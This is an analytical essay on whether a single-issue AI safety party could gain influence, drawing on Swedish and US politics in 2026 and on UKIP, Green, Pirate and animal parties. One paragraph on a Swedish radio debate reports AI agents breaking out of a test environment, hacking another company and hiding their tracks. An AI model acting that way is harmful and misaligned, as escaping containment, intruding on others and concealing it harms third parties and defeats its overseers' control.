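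An AI safety party would also start without the strong association with its issue that green parties have with the environment. About half of Americans agree with neither major party on AI, which leaves as much room for an established party that moves first as for a new one.

The size of the newcomer matters too. Abou-Chadi measured the effect of rising vote shares, and a party with a few tenths of a per cent gives its rivals almost nothing to react to. *Radical right success and mainstream parties’ anti-immigrant policy shifts* (Abou-Chadi and Krause, 2018) used electoral thresholds to separate the effect of a party's success from that of public opinion. A party that just passes the threshold has about as much support as one that just misses it, but only the first enters parliament. Established parties moved further against immigration after the radical right entered parliament. A near miss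 would therefore probably deprive an AI safety party of influence as well as seats.

### The US Greens and the Democratic platform

Kuperman cites two kinds of evidence that a losing party can change a larger party's positions in the United States. One is the Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions through public investment. The Green candidate Jill Stein ran on it in 2012, and the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a version in Congress in 2019. But the idea had other possible sources. The journalist Thomas Friedman had called for a "Green New Deal" in 2007, and a group of British economists and campaigners published a plan with that name in 2008.

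The other is a study that links Green candidates in competitive elections to more environmental Democratic platforms. Kuperman rightly calls the case "not airtight". Greens are more likely to stand where many voters care about the environment, and Democrats there have reason to adopt greener platforms whether or not a Green stands. To separate the Greens' influence from the voters', a researcher would need to compare similar districts with and without a Green candidate, or follow the same Democrats before and after one entered.

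Campaign advertising gives some support to a weaker claim, that new rivals can get established parties to talk about more issues. In US House races between 2000 and 2004, major-party candidates, especially incumbents, advertised on a wider range of issues where the threat from third parties was greater. A new party might therefore get a member of Congress to mention AI in an advertisement, but this evidence does not show that it could get them to vote for a law. The Democrats' support for environmental policy owes at least as much to large organisations that worked inside the party for decades as to competition from other parties.

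### What UKIP won without seats

The UK Independence Party (UKIP) is the strongest example of a small party that achieved its main goal. It formed in 1993 to take Britain out of the European Union. In the 2010 general election it won 3 per cent of the vote and no seats. In January 2013 the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on membership if his party won the next election outright. The Conservatives won a majority in 2015, while UKIP won almost 3.9 million votes, or 12.6 per cent, but only one seat. In the June 2016 referendum, 52 per cent of voters chose to leave.

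UKIP influenced Cameron, but its influence is easy to exaggerate. He promised a referendum more than a year before UKIP came first in the 2014 European election, and UKIP had no MPs when he made the promise. Many of his own MPs had wanted a referendum for years, and about 80 had defied him by voting for one in October 2011. UKIP's rise in the polls strengthened their argument, because they could now say that the Conservatives would lose seats if he refused.

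Cameron's promise of a referendum also failed to bring UKIP's voters back. The party quadrupled its share of the vote between 2010 and 2015, as one would expect from the research on the radical right. It collapsed only after the referendum, because it had got what it wanted, and won under 2 per cent in 2017.

Several things made UKIP's success unusual. In 1999 Britain began electing its members of the European Parliament by proportional representation, which gave UKIP seats, salaries and regular publicity while winner-take-all elections kept it out of the Commons. Its voters came disproportionately from one large party, so the leader of that party knew whose votes were at risk. From about 2010 UKIP also tied EU membership to immigration, which voters already ranked among the most important issues.

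Above all, the British government could meet the demand to leave the EU on its own. Parliament could call a referendum and, if voters chose to leave, take the country out with or without a deal. Neither the British nor the Swedish parliament can end the race to superintelligence alone, even if it adopts an AI safety party's whole programme.

An earlier British party comes closer to the AI safety model. The financier James Goldsmith founded the Referendum Party in 1994 to demand a vote on Britain's relations with Europe, and spent about £20 million on its campaign in the 1997 general election. It won about 810,000 votes, 2.6 per cent, and no seats. But before the election, both the Conservatives and Labour had promised not to adopt the euro without a referendum. Goldsmith's money and the Conservatives' divisions over Europe both contributed to this. The promise was also easy to make, because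 a party can adopt a newcomer's demand for a referendum without yet taking a position on the issue itself, in this case the euro.

### Swedish parties on AI in 2026

Sweden's established parties mostly ignored the question of human control over AI. Säfvelin (2026), in *Politiken måste intressera sig för AI* ("Politics must take an interest in AI"), reported that Maja Fjaestad, who had just presented a report on progressive AI policy with Simon Vinge, complained in June 2026 that nobody was treating AI as a political issue. Four days before the September election, Arpi (2026), in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar* ("The AI revolution demands more than politicians' answers"), noted that Swedish politicians wanted to move faster on AI while the AI companies themselves were asking for a slowdown. Debates that began with the loss of human control soon turned to conditions for business.

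In the last of Swedish Radio's three election programmes on AI, the presenter, Erika Mårtensson, asked representatives of all eight parties in parliament to raise a hand if they thought pausing development of the most powerful systems was a good idea. As Heath recounts, only Anton Bylin of the Green Party did. Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party argued that the United States and China would carry on regardless, leaving development to those who do not follow the rules.

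Mårtensson had also given the politicians a recent example. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of an isolated test environment, hacked into another company and tried to cover their tracks. None of the politicians discussed it. Those who mentioned safety talked about defence, institutes and competitiveness.

She called for a second show of hands on whether Sweden needed a major tax review, in case AI shrinks the revenue from taxes on work. The four opposition parties said yes and the four behind the government said no. So the established parties had already fitted AI's economic effects into their usual disagreements, whereas seven of the eight, from left to right, rejected a pause. An AI safety party has much more room on a pause than on tax.

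Bylin's raised hand was awkward for RegleraAI.nu because anyone who wanted a pause and had heard the programme could vote for the Greens, who were already in parliament and belonged to the side that went on to win a narrow majority. Raising a hand in a radio studio committed the Greens to very little, and they did not make the pause a main theme of their campaign. But a voter afraid of wasting a vote might reasonably have settled for them.

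### American parties on AI in 2026

The most radical proposal in Washington came from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the definitions would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

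The bill contains most of what an AI safety party would ask for, and its sponsors introduced it even though they had lost no votes to such a party. But they do not speak for the Democratic leadership. In the same month, Wilkins said politicians in both parties were unwilling to act on voters' distrust of the industry, which spends heavily against candidates who favour regulation.

Republicans have disagreed openly about AI regulation since at least 2025. In July of that year the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after the Republican Marsha Blackburn turned against it. Her fellow Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal then proposed that developers be required to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed the Future of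 Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. Trump nevertheless signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

A third party would compete with Hawley and Blackburn as well as with Sanders. It might strengthen them by showing their colleagues that votes are at stake, as UKIP did for Conservative opponents of the EU. It could also take enough votes from one of them in a close race to elect someone worse on AI safety.

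### Will existing parties adopt the issue anyway?

Many people who hear of an AI safety party question the need for one, since 60 or 80 per cent of the public already wants stricter rules. They argue that some established party will eventually adopt such a popular policy, and can do far more to advance it.

Denmark is good evidence that a movement can change policy through established parties without a successful party of its own. Meguid (2009), in *An Analysis of Niche Party Fortunes in Western Europe*, notes that the German Greens reached 8.3 per cent of the vote between 1970 and 2000, while the Danish Greens never got more than 1.4 per cent in a country that was just as environmentally friendly. Danish activists campaigned against nuclear power outside parliament from 1974 and persuaded parties that already had seats. In 1985 the Danish parliament dropped nuclear power from its energy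 plans, a result the German Greens waited decades for.

The same approach went wrong in Sweden. In the 1970s the Centre Party, an old farmers' party, became the leading opponent of nuclear power, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, won the 1976 election partly on a promise to start no new reactors. He needed two pro-nuclear parties to form a government, and one reactor started up almost at once. His government broke apart over the issue in 1978. In a 1980 referendum, all three options promised to phase out nuclear power eventually but differed on how fast. Activists who felt the established parties had cheated them founded the Green Party the next year.

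The difference depended less on public opinion than on the established party's other aims. Opposing nuclear power was one of the Centre Party's many aims, and the party gave way on it when refusing would have meant losing the government. An established party that adopted AI safety would be tempted to do the same the first time an AI company offered to build a large data centre in a poor region, or an ally asked for help in the race with China.

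Public support for regulation also puts little pressure on established parties, because so few people vote on the issue. Seven of Sweden's eight parties rejected a pause during an election campaign and seem to have lost no votes over it. Established parties will therefore probably adopt the easier parts of AI safety, such as institutes and reporting duties, and leave the harder parts until voters or events force them to act. A new party could help apply that pressure, but only if it could take votes from them, which RegleraAI.nu could not.

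### Would a party make its opponents reject AI safety?

A new party might lead established parties to oppose AI safety. When Kuperman proposed a US AI safety party, Seth Herd replied that environmental concerns had become gridlocked because once one party takes up a cause, the other wants to defeat it. Kuperman answered that taking moderate positions on everything else would reduce the risk, and that having one party for AI safety and one against would still be better than having two that ignore it.

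American environmental policy changed in much the way Herd describes. In 1970 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act with no votes against it, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. As late as 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, wanted a national limit on carbon emissions. The next year only eight Republicans in the House voted for a bill to create one. By January 2020, 78 per cent of Democrats but only 21 per cent of Republicans told Pew that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

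The US Green Party had little to do with the partisan divide over the environment. The political scientist David Karol (2019) describes how interest groups and the major parties changed each other. Environmentalists moved towards the Democrats because they were fighting business lobbies with ties to the Republicans. In the 1970s, the traits that shaped voters' opinions on the environment also largely predicted how members of Congress voted on it. Later, members had reason to set aside their own views and follow the groups allied with their party.

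AI could take the same path without any new party. If the companies come to rely on one side for protection and the campaigners on the other for votes, most politicians will adopt their party's position. Sanders's sponsorship of the best-known ban may already encourage some Republicans to see it as a left-wing cause. Hawley and Bannon make that view harder to hold, and an organisation with no ties to either big party might also help a little to counter it.

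German evidence suggests that a new party can provoke a backlash. In *Green Party Entry and Conservative Backlash*, Arend, Ellger and Valentim (2025) estimate that after the Greens first entered a state parliament, support for the Christian Democrats, the main conservative party, was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points higher at the next federal election than it would otherwise have been. Polls from twelve Western European democracies showed a similar rise for centre-right parties after Greens entered parliament.

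In a 1983 survey, conservative voters objected more to how the Greens behaved than to their policies. Green members brought flowers, banners and knitting to parliament, ignored the dress code and gave up their seats halfway through the term so that others could have a turn. A professor of mathematical statistics who calls for an international treaty on AI is unlikely to cause the same alarm. The conservatives gained votes but still changed policy. In 1986, one of their leaders called the Greens' support for protests a threat to democracy, but that same year, weeks after the Chernobyl disaster, their government created Germany's first federal environment ministry.

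Policies can also cause a backlash, especially when households pay for them. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, argues that anger at climate policy probably hurts centre-left parties and helps the right, especially the far right. Arend and colleagues cite a Dutch case in which voters exposed to higher energy costs moved from the Greens towards the radical right. A pause on superintelligence would not raise household energy bills, and people could keep the AI they already use. They would miss out on future growth and inventions, which is harder to resent, but investors and AI companies would notice the loss at once.

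American opinion on AI in 2026 was much less partisan than opinion on climate. In Politico's survey about the imaginary AI project, Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to say they would stop. The gap was 24 points on local data centres in the University of Massachusetts poll, and 57 points on climate in Pew's. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about priorities and the other two asked what people wanted. But on both AI questions most Republicans and most Democrats were on the same side, which has not been true of climate for a long time.

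Whether Kuperman is right to prefer a divided country to an indifferent one depends on how many votes a measure needs. In Sweden, a bare majority in parliament could set up an AI safety institute over the other side's objections. In the United States, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and a formal treaty with China to pause AI would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting. Neither party has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so if one of them made opposition to AI safety part of its identity, such a treaty could not pass.

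## How a one-issue party takes positions on everything else

Kuperman hoped moderate positions on everything else would keep AI safety from becoming one side's cause. They were also Kuperman's answer to a more basic objection, raised in the comments on *The Case for a Pro-AI-Safety Political Party in the US*. The critic granted that some people, perhaps many, care about AI safety, but thought almost nobody cares only about that. Even for voters who put AI first, it may make up less than a fifth of what they want from politics. A party in parliament also has to vote on everything, from hospital budgets to fishing quotas.

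Kuperman largely agreed, noting that even green parties have policies on more than climate. The programme Kuperman proposed would rest on evidence-based policy, personal liberty and democracy, with no clear lean to left or right in cultural disputes. For people who lose their jobs to AI, Kuperman suggested a dividend funded by taxes on AI and robotics companies, a basic income or a federal job guarantee, whichever is most popular. Choosing by popularity is a weakness, because the three policies differ greatly in cost and in who supports them, and voters may notice that the party has no preference of its own.

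A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what silence on other issues could cost. Take a voter who gives AI a fifth of the weight and everything else four fifths, and who fully agrees with the AI safety party about AI. If the party says nothing about the rest, the voter can only guess, and might expect to agree with it half the time. The party then scores

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

An established party that ignores AI scores zero on the first part, but it still scores above 0.6 with a voter who agrees with it on more than 75 per cent of everything else, as many loyal voters probably do.

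If this voter agreed with 60 per cent of a centrist programme, the AI safety party's score would rise to 0.68, and the established party would need more than 85 per cent agreement to beat it. A left-wing programme might match the views of left-wing voters 80 per cent of the time and those of right-wing voters 20 per cent. The party would score 0.84 with the first group, which is higher than any party that ignored AI could score, and 0.36 with the second. Taking a side therefore appeals to half the electorate more strongly than a centrist programme appeals to anyone. But left-wing voters already have left-wing parties, and one of those could match the AI safety party's score by adopting its AI policy.

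### Six ways to vote on a budget and a migration bill

Suppose a left bloc holds 170 of the 349 seats in the Swedish parliament, a right bloc holds 165 and an AI safety party holds 14. Parliament first chooses between two complete budgets, one from each bloc. It then votes on a bill from the right that would make asylum harder to get, which the left opposes. The AI safety party could act in at least six ways.

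| What the party does | Budget vote | Migration bill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | The left's budget passes, 170 to 165 | The bill fails, 165 to 170 | The larger bloc always wins |
| Lets its members vote freely | If ten back the right and four the left, the right's budget passes, 175 to 174 | Depends on the members' private views | Voters don't know what they are choosing |
| Lets supporters decide | Supporters choose one of two complete budgets | Supporters vote for or against | A small, active group may decide, and leaders cannot make firm deals |
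| Trades its votes for AI policy | It backs the bloc that offers more on AI | It backs or blocks the bill in return for an AI law | Supporters who care about asylum may feel betrayed |
| Follows a centrist programme | It backs the budget closer to its own | It probably asks for a milder bill | It needs a policy on everything and competes with existing centre parties |
| Joins the left or the right | It backs its bloc's budget | It votes with its bloc | It loses supporters on the other side |

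Abstaining here has the same result as voting with the left, so it is not neutral. A party that abstained on everything would also have trouble justifying its 14 salaries.

Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party was in roughly this position. He won a Senate seat for Victoria in 2013 with about half a per cent of first-preference votes, helped by preferences from other small parties. Hardly anyone can have voted for him because of his views on asylum, but in December 2014 he supported a bill to bring back temporary visas for refugees who had arrived by boat, which passed by 34 votes to 32. The government had promised to release children from detention on Christmas Island if the bill passed, and Muir complained that he had to choose between a bad decision and a worse one.

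A free vote would be easier to defend if each candidate stood in a separate district and could tell voters there his or her views on asylum. Most Swedes vote for a party's list, so they would have to research 14 people. In the example above, the national budget depends on how those 14 split.

Letting members vote on a party's other positions gives them more say, but those who vote may not represent the party's wider electorate. In January 2014, Italy's Five Star Movement asked its registered members online whether to abolish the crime of illegal immigration. They voted to abolish it by 15,839 to 9,093, and the movement's senators followed the result. A few months earlier, its leaders had disowned the same proposal, writing that including it in their programme would have ruined them at the polls. About 25,000 people had decided the position of a movement with 8.7 million voters. An AI safety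 party's members might be just as unlike its voters, since the people most willing to vote online on a budget every autumn would probably be activists.

Trading votes follows most directly from the belief that AI could kill everyone. Anyone who firmly believes this should accept almost any budget in return for a real chance of a pause. But most of the party's voters would not believe it that firmly. They might accept a slightly higher income tax in exchange for an AI law, but many would not accept the deportation of their neighbours.

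The German Greens lost some conservative environmentalists by moving left, but still did far better than the party those people founded. One of the Greens' early slogans was that they were neither left nor right but in front, and one of their best-known founders, Herbert Gruhl, had sat in parliament as a Christian Democrat. He quit the Greens as they moved left, and in 1982 he founded a more conservative ecological party, the ÖDP. The Greens entered the national parliament in 1983, but the ÖDP has never won a seat there.

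### Do niche parties gain by moderating or broadening?

Kuperman's programme combines moderation with a wider range of issues, and the two have different effects on votes. The best-known study of moderation is *Are Niche Parties Fundamentally Different from Mainstream Parties?* (2006), by James Adams, Michael Clark, Lawrence Ezrow and Garrett Glasgow. They used election manifestos to track the left–right positions of parties in eight Western European democracies between 1976 and 1998. Communist, green and nationalist parties that moved towards the centre tended to lose votes at the next election, while mainstream parties that did so did not.

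Ezrow (2008), in *On the inverse relationship between votes and proximity for niche parties*, found a similar pattern by comparing where parties in twelve Western European countries stood at given points between 1984 and 1998. Niche parties far from the centre won more support than moderate niche parties, whereas mainstream parties did worse when they were more radical.

These studies are imperfect evidence against a centrist AI safety party. Unlike a communist party that moves to the centre, a party that wants to pause AI can adopt a moderate tax policy without giving up what its voters chose it for. The equivalent move would be to ask for an AI safety institute instead of a pause, and the studies suggest that the party's supporters would punish it for that.

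Later studies also distinguish more between niche parties than the early ones did. Using newer data, Hjermitslev and Bergman (2025) found in *Who's a part(y) of this family?* that only non-economic niche parties still follow the opinions of their own supporters. This group includes green and nationalist parties, and would include an AI safety party.

In 2020, Bergman and Flatt measured how many issues niche parties emphasised and whether a wider range won them votes. Nationalist parties gained from broadening, but green parties risked losing support. *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone* (Bergman and Efe, 2025) explains that voters find nationalist parties credible on several subjects, but associate green parties so closely with the environment that their promises on other matters carry less weight. Voters would probably have the same doubt about AI safety researchers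 who announced a policy on hospitals.

Bergman and Efe tested the idea on parties that represent a region or an ethnic group, such as those of the Basque Country and Catalonia. These may be the closest match for an AI safety party, because their main demand appeals to people on both the left and the right, and a firm position on taxes would drive some of them away. The data cover 152 results for such parties, from 64 elections in eight countries between 1968 and 2020. For each party the researchers compared the change in its vote share with the change in how narrowly its manifesto focused on its special issues. In their main model, the effect of a narrower focus on the party's vote is

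−6.99 + 1.78 × N,

where N is the effective number of parties in parliament, a count that gives larger parties more weight. The effect turns positive at about four parties and becomes statistically clear at about 4.75. The Swedish parliament elected in 2022 had an effective number of about 5.2, so a party of this kind would have done better there by keeping to its main issue. Where N is close to two, as in the US Congress, the formula favours broadening, which would support Kuperman. But the eight countries include no pure two-party system, so this is an extrapolation. The gain from a narrow focus also shrinks for parties that are already very specialised.

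Parties often change their programmes because they expect to lose votes, so in manifesto studies a broader programme may come before a defeat without causing it. Kamphorst and Abou-Chadi (2022), in *Green Going Mainstream*, avoided this problem by running experiments around Germany's 2021 election. They showed 3,500 adults advertisements from a Green candidate. Some saw a message about climate alone, while others saw one that added either social justice or economic growth. Adding social justice made people more willing to vote Green and did not put off the party's core voters. Adding growth made the candidate seem more competent on the economy, but it won no extra votes and made core voters less likely to support the party.

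The German Greens also let the researchers vary their Facebook advertising by postcode in two constituencies. The advertisements seemed to raise the Green vote by about 2 per cent, but this overall effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between areas. The message about climate and social justice seemed to work better than the one about growth.

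A third experiment varied the party's position on eight policies. People who would not normally consider voting Green were 5.2 per cent more likely to choose the party if it did not want to ban domestic flights, while Green voters hardly cared either way. An AI safety party could use the same method to find out which positions attract new voters without putting off many of its existing ones.

Kamphorst and Abou-Chadi think a party can safely broaden its platform once voters trust it on its main issue. The Greens had spent four decades earning that trust, and their voters already leaned left on economic questions. A new AI safety party would have neither advantage, so these results are weak evidence on whether it should broaden its platform in its first election.

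A one-issue party might instead try to stay vague on other issues. In *Everything to Everyone* (2014), Zeynep Somer-Topcu lists ways parties try to widen their appeal, including staying silent on some issues and taking moderate positions on some but more extreme ones on others. She argues that a broad appeal can win votes if the party keeps its existing supporters while persuading new ones. The Loop's *How voter availability shapes parties’ policy priorities* adds that some of those new voters may be out of reach. Supporters of the far-right AfD in Germany, for example, are now largely unmoved by appeals from mainstream parties, so a party that changed its programme to win them would annoy its own base for little gain.

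Vagueness may work better in European elections, where single-issue parties tend to do well, according to Democratic Audit's *Why do 'niche parties' perform so well in European and subnational elections?* (2019). Nigel Farage's Brexit Party won 30.7 per cent of the British vote in the May 2019 European election without publishing a manifesto. Farage wanted to keep left-wing and right-wing Leave voters together, and promised policies on other matters later. He had published some by the December general election, in which the party won 2 per cent. It had stood aside in 317 Conservative seats to avoid splitting the Leave vote, so the fall was due more to the Conservatives' adoption of Brexit than to the new policies.

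### The Swedish and German Pirate parties

The Swedish Pirate Party began as a nearly pure single-issue party. Rick Falkvinge founded it on 1 January 2006 to loosen copyright, abolish patents and protect privacy, and it took no position on anything else. If it held the balance of power, it planned to support whichever bloc would give it the most on those three demands, which is the fourth option in the table.

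Sweden's Pirate Party won 0.6 per cent of the vote in the national election of September 2006, a few months after police seized the servers of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. In April 2009 a court sentenced the four men behind the site to prison, and tens of thousands of people joined the party within weeks. It won 7.1 per cent in the European election that June, but only 0.65 per cent in the 2010 national election.

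Falkvinge stepped down at the start of 2011, and under his successor, Anna Troberg, the party gradually developed policies on other subjects. In 2014 it won 2.2 per cent in the European election, losing both its seats, and 0.4 per cent in the national election. It had also failed in national elections with its earlier, narrower programme. The public had also lost interest in its cause. Spotify, which started in Sweden in 2008, gave people a cheap and legal way to listen to music, so far fewer had a reason to be angry about copyright.

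Germany's Pirates, founded the same year, argued about their programme from early on. The *Kernis*, from the German for "core", wanted to keep to the internet and civil liberties, while the *Vollis* wanted a full programme. The party won 2 per cent in the 2009 national election after campaigning against a law to block websites. Over the next two years the *Vollis* largely prevailed. At a congress in December 2011, members backed an unconditional basic income with just over the two-thirds majority required.

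The party had already won 8.9 per cent and 15 seats in Berlin that September with a programme that included free public transport. In spring 2012 it entered three more state parliaments with between 7.4 and 8.2 per cent, and one national poll put it at 13 per cent. A broad programme did not stop people from voting for it. But it won only 2.2 per cent in the national election of September 2013, and by 2017 it had fallen to 0.4 per cent and lost every state seat.

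Programme disputes contributed to the collapse, mainly because the party had no good way to settle them. Any member could attend a congress and vote, but congresses could not keep up with questions from journalists and parliaments. Between congresses, members debated proposals in LiquidFeedback, software that let them lend their votes to people they trusted. So many did this that Martin Haase, a linguist who held no party office, controlled more than 150 votes. Other members objected to recording votes under members' names, since the party stood for privacy. In May 2013 a proposal to let members make binding decisions online narrowly failed.

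The leaders also quarrelled in public, often on Twitter, about money and one another's conduct, and that may have done more damage than any policy. In June 2013, three months before the election, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and newspapers widely covered the party's founding issue. The Pirates, who had already lost the public's confidence, gained almost nothing from the coverage. This matters for AI safety because many advocates expect an incident to bring them voters.

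The German Pirate Party brought together people who cared about copyright and privacy but disagreed about nearly everything else. After the party declined, its former national leader, Bernd Schlömer, joined the pro-business Free Democrats. Christopher Lauer and Martin Delius had both led its group in the Berlin parliament; Lauer joined the Social Democrats and Delius joined the Left. An AI safety party would recruit people with similarly varied views on other issues.

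*Niche Parties and Social Movements* (Blings, 2018) draws on interviews with people from movements and from green and Pirate parties to argue that roots in a social movement help a niche party. The movement keeps the issue on voters' minds, strengthens the party's reputation for caring about it and gives it allies outside parliament. The Greens grew out of large environmental and anti-nuclear movements, whereas an AI safety party would have to rely on groups like PauseAI, which are still small.

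### The Dutch Party for the Animals

The Dutch Party for the Animals handled the problem better. Marianne Thieme and two other animal advocates founded it in 2002, and it won half a per cent of the vote in 2003. In 2006, when several well-known Dutch writers appeared on its list, it won 1.8 per cent and two seats, becoming the first animal party to enter a national parliament.

From the start, the Dutch Party for the Animals had to vote on budgets and asylum. It derived its positions from four principles: compassion, sustainability, personal freedom and personal responsibility. A voter who knew these could roughly guess how the party would vote on a bill it had never mentioned. Its leader, Marianne Thieme, also ended her speeches in parliament, whatever their subject, by saying that factory farming must end. The party's programme grew to cover most subjects, but it remained known for its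 founding cause.

The Dutch Party for the Animals has won between 1.3 and 3.8 per cent of the vote since 2006. It peaked at six seats in 2021 and held three after the 2025 election. It has had internal disputes, including one that led a member of parliament to leave and keep her seat in 2019, but it has never collapsed as the Pirates did. The political scientist Simon Otjes found that other Dutch parties paid more attention to animals after it entered parliament.

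An AI safety party could copy much of this. It might say that powerful technology must stay under human control, that whoever creates a risk should pay for it, and that laws should take future generations into account. Those principles offer some guidance on budgets, since they favour long-term investment and taxes on pollution. They hardly help with asylum, so the party would still need a position on that.

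The Party for the Animals owes its seats in large part to the Dutch electoral system. It has never won 4 per cent of the vote in a national election, so under Sweden's 4 per cent threshold the same support would have given it no seats in over twenty years.

### Who might vote for an AI safety party

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone are too few to sustain a party, so it would need voters with other complaints about AI. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, calls jobs and child safety the major AI issues of the moment and expects more to follow. How well each group would fit in the party depends on the laws it wants.

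Workers are the largest group. Seth Herd, commenting on Kuperman's first version, thought AI safety politics would become much more powerful if people grew worried about losing their jobs before anyone built an AI capable of taking over. But according to Gage, unions want different things. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring and resist a halt. Teachers' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates close to the AI industry. Actors and writers want companies to ask for their consent and pay them before training AI on their work. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, has not united these unions behind a single position.

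RegleraAI.nu would have had little to offer any of them. For example, an illustrator who has lost commissions objects to existing systems, which the party did not want to restrict. A party that wanted workers' votes would need something like Kuperman's dividend or job guarantee, and would have to explain how to pay for it if a pause slowed the industry it planned to tax.

Parents agree with AI safety advocates that companies should answer for what their products do, but they disagree among themselves about remedies. According to Gage, groups such as Fairplay and Encode want companies to have a legal duty of care towards children and to check users' ages. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that age checks would amount to an identity checkpoint for the whole internet. A party that included both former Pirate Party members and worried parents could face this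 dispute from the start. A duty of care could be written broadly enough to cover loss of control of AI too, but age checks would not address that risk.

Religious voters would have concerns about AI other than the risk of extinction. When Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, he explained his choice of name partly by AI, which he said posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour, much as the industrial revolution had in the time of Leo XIII. A believer may support a ban simply because they think nobody should build a mind superior to humans, but could still reject Kuperman's liberal programme over abortion or euthanasia.

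A core demand can also offend religious voters by itself. In 2011 Thieme persuaded the Dutch lower house to ban slaughter without stunning, over the objections of Jewish and Muslim organisations. The Senate rejected the bill a year later. An AI safety party is unlikely to face religious objections of that kind to a superintelligence ban.

Opponents of data centres could join the party in demanding a national moratorium, which would fit the party's aims better than local bans because it would limit the computing power available to train new models. But the party would lose the support of the building trades by making that demand.

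Many of these groups have not yet taken a side on AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls AI a rare important issue on which politicians, commentators and voters, including conservatives, are still making up their minds. The Republican Party includes both voters who dislike the technology companies and donors who fund those companies, and a new party could hope to win some of those voters.

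### AI safety advocates and AI populists

An alliance with AI populists is the most tempting one for an AI safety party and the hardest to judge. Gage's guide to American AI politics distinguishes this newer group, which did well in the 2026 midterms, from AI safety advocates. Safety advocates focus on what advanced AI might do, while populists focus on who has power over it. Populists are mostly open to the technology but oppose the corruption, surveillance and concentration of wealth that they think come with it. They object to present harms such as job losses and deepfakes in their own right, and also use them to organise people around larger demands.

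AI safety advocates and populists often use the same words for different policies. Safety advocates use "accountability" to mean testing models, while populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Public ownership would solve much of the populists' problem, but a state laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence just as a private one could. Breaking up the largest companies could make an AI safety party's task harder, because inspectors would have more developers to watch and more of them would be racing each other.

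They do agree on several laws. Both want companies to test powerful systems before release and pay for the damage they cause. Both opposed the attempt to stop American states from making their own AI laws. Many populists also want to halt new data centres, which would slow the development of larger models, although some think this is the wrong thing to campaign for. Some populists support a "token tax" on the text that AI models process, as a way to force the companies to negotiate. The tax could also raise money for displaced workers, but a government that came to depend on the revenue would have a reason to want more AI, which would work against a party seeking a pause.

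Money divides AI safety advocates and populists more sharply than policy does. Gage reports that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave $40 million to the main political network for AI safety. Guardrails Alliance says it aims to make AI money politically toxic, though some of its own donors work for AI companies. A party that took Anthropic's money would struggle to win over populists, and one that refused it would need to find thousands of small donors. AI safety advocates also disagree about Anthropic, which some see as hypocritical and others as their best hope.

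The two groups also have different plans for the existing parties. AI safety funders want both Republicans and Democrats to adopt the issue, while many populists want the Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action, a group allied with the populists, wrote to politicians in October 2026, warning them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. A new party could make the same threat, but if it became known as a progressive party, it would lose the religious and Republican voters it had hoped to win.

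Talking about extinction need not drive populists away. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about a catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The essay nevertheless advises campaigners who want the public to act to start with something closer to people's lives, and to save the extinction argument for politicians. ControlAI has used that argument to persuade more than a hundred politicians in Britain. The experiments measured worry, so they cannot show whether the same people would support the same party.

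Mandatory testing and liability are the most promising common ground, because they give parents, populists and people who fear superintelligence part of what they want without requiring them to agree on why. A unionised teacher and a conservative churchgoer could both vote for a party that demanded these measures. But when an asylum bill came to a vote, the party would have to disappoint one of them, and it would also lose that voter's trust if it had not said in advance how it would vote.

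## How a small party joins or supports a government

A party with 14 of 349 seats needs other parties' votes to pass an AI law, so it can offer its own votes to a larger party that wants to govern and ask for the law in return. Where no party has a majority, most of this bargaining happens in the weeks after an election. The parties work out which combinations have enough seats, choose partners, write an agreement, share out the ministries and look for ways to hold one another to the deal.

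### Counting to 175

In a parliament of 349 members, a majority is 175. Suppose again that a left bloc has 170 seats, a right bloc 165 and an AI safety party 14. Neither bloc has a majority, but any two of the three together do. Left and right have 335 seats, left and AI safety 184, and right and AI safety 179. The AI safety party is pivotal, meaning that it can give either bloc a majority by supporting it.

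In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this kind of power. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a minority into a majority. Three parties can join in six orders. In this parliament the second party to join always completes the majority, and each party comes second in two of the six orders. Each therefore has an index of one third, although the left has twelve times as many seats as the AI safety party.

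If six seats move from the right to the left, the split becomes 176, 159 and 14. The left now completes the majority whenever it joins, so its index is 1 and the other two have zero. The AI safety party has the same voters as before, but its seats can no longer decide which side has a majority.

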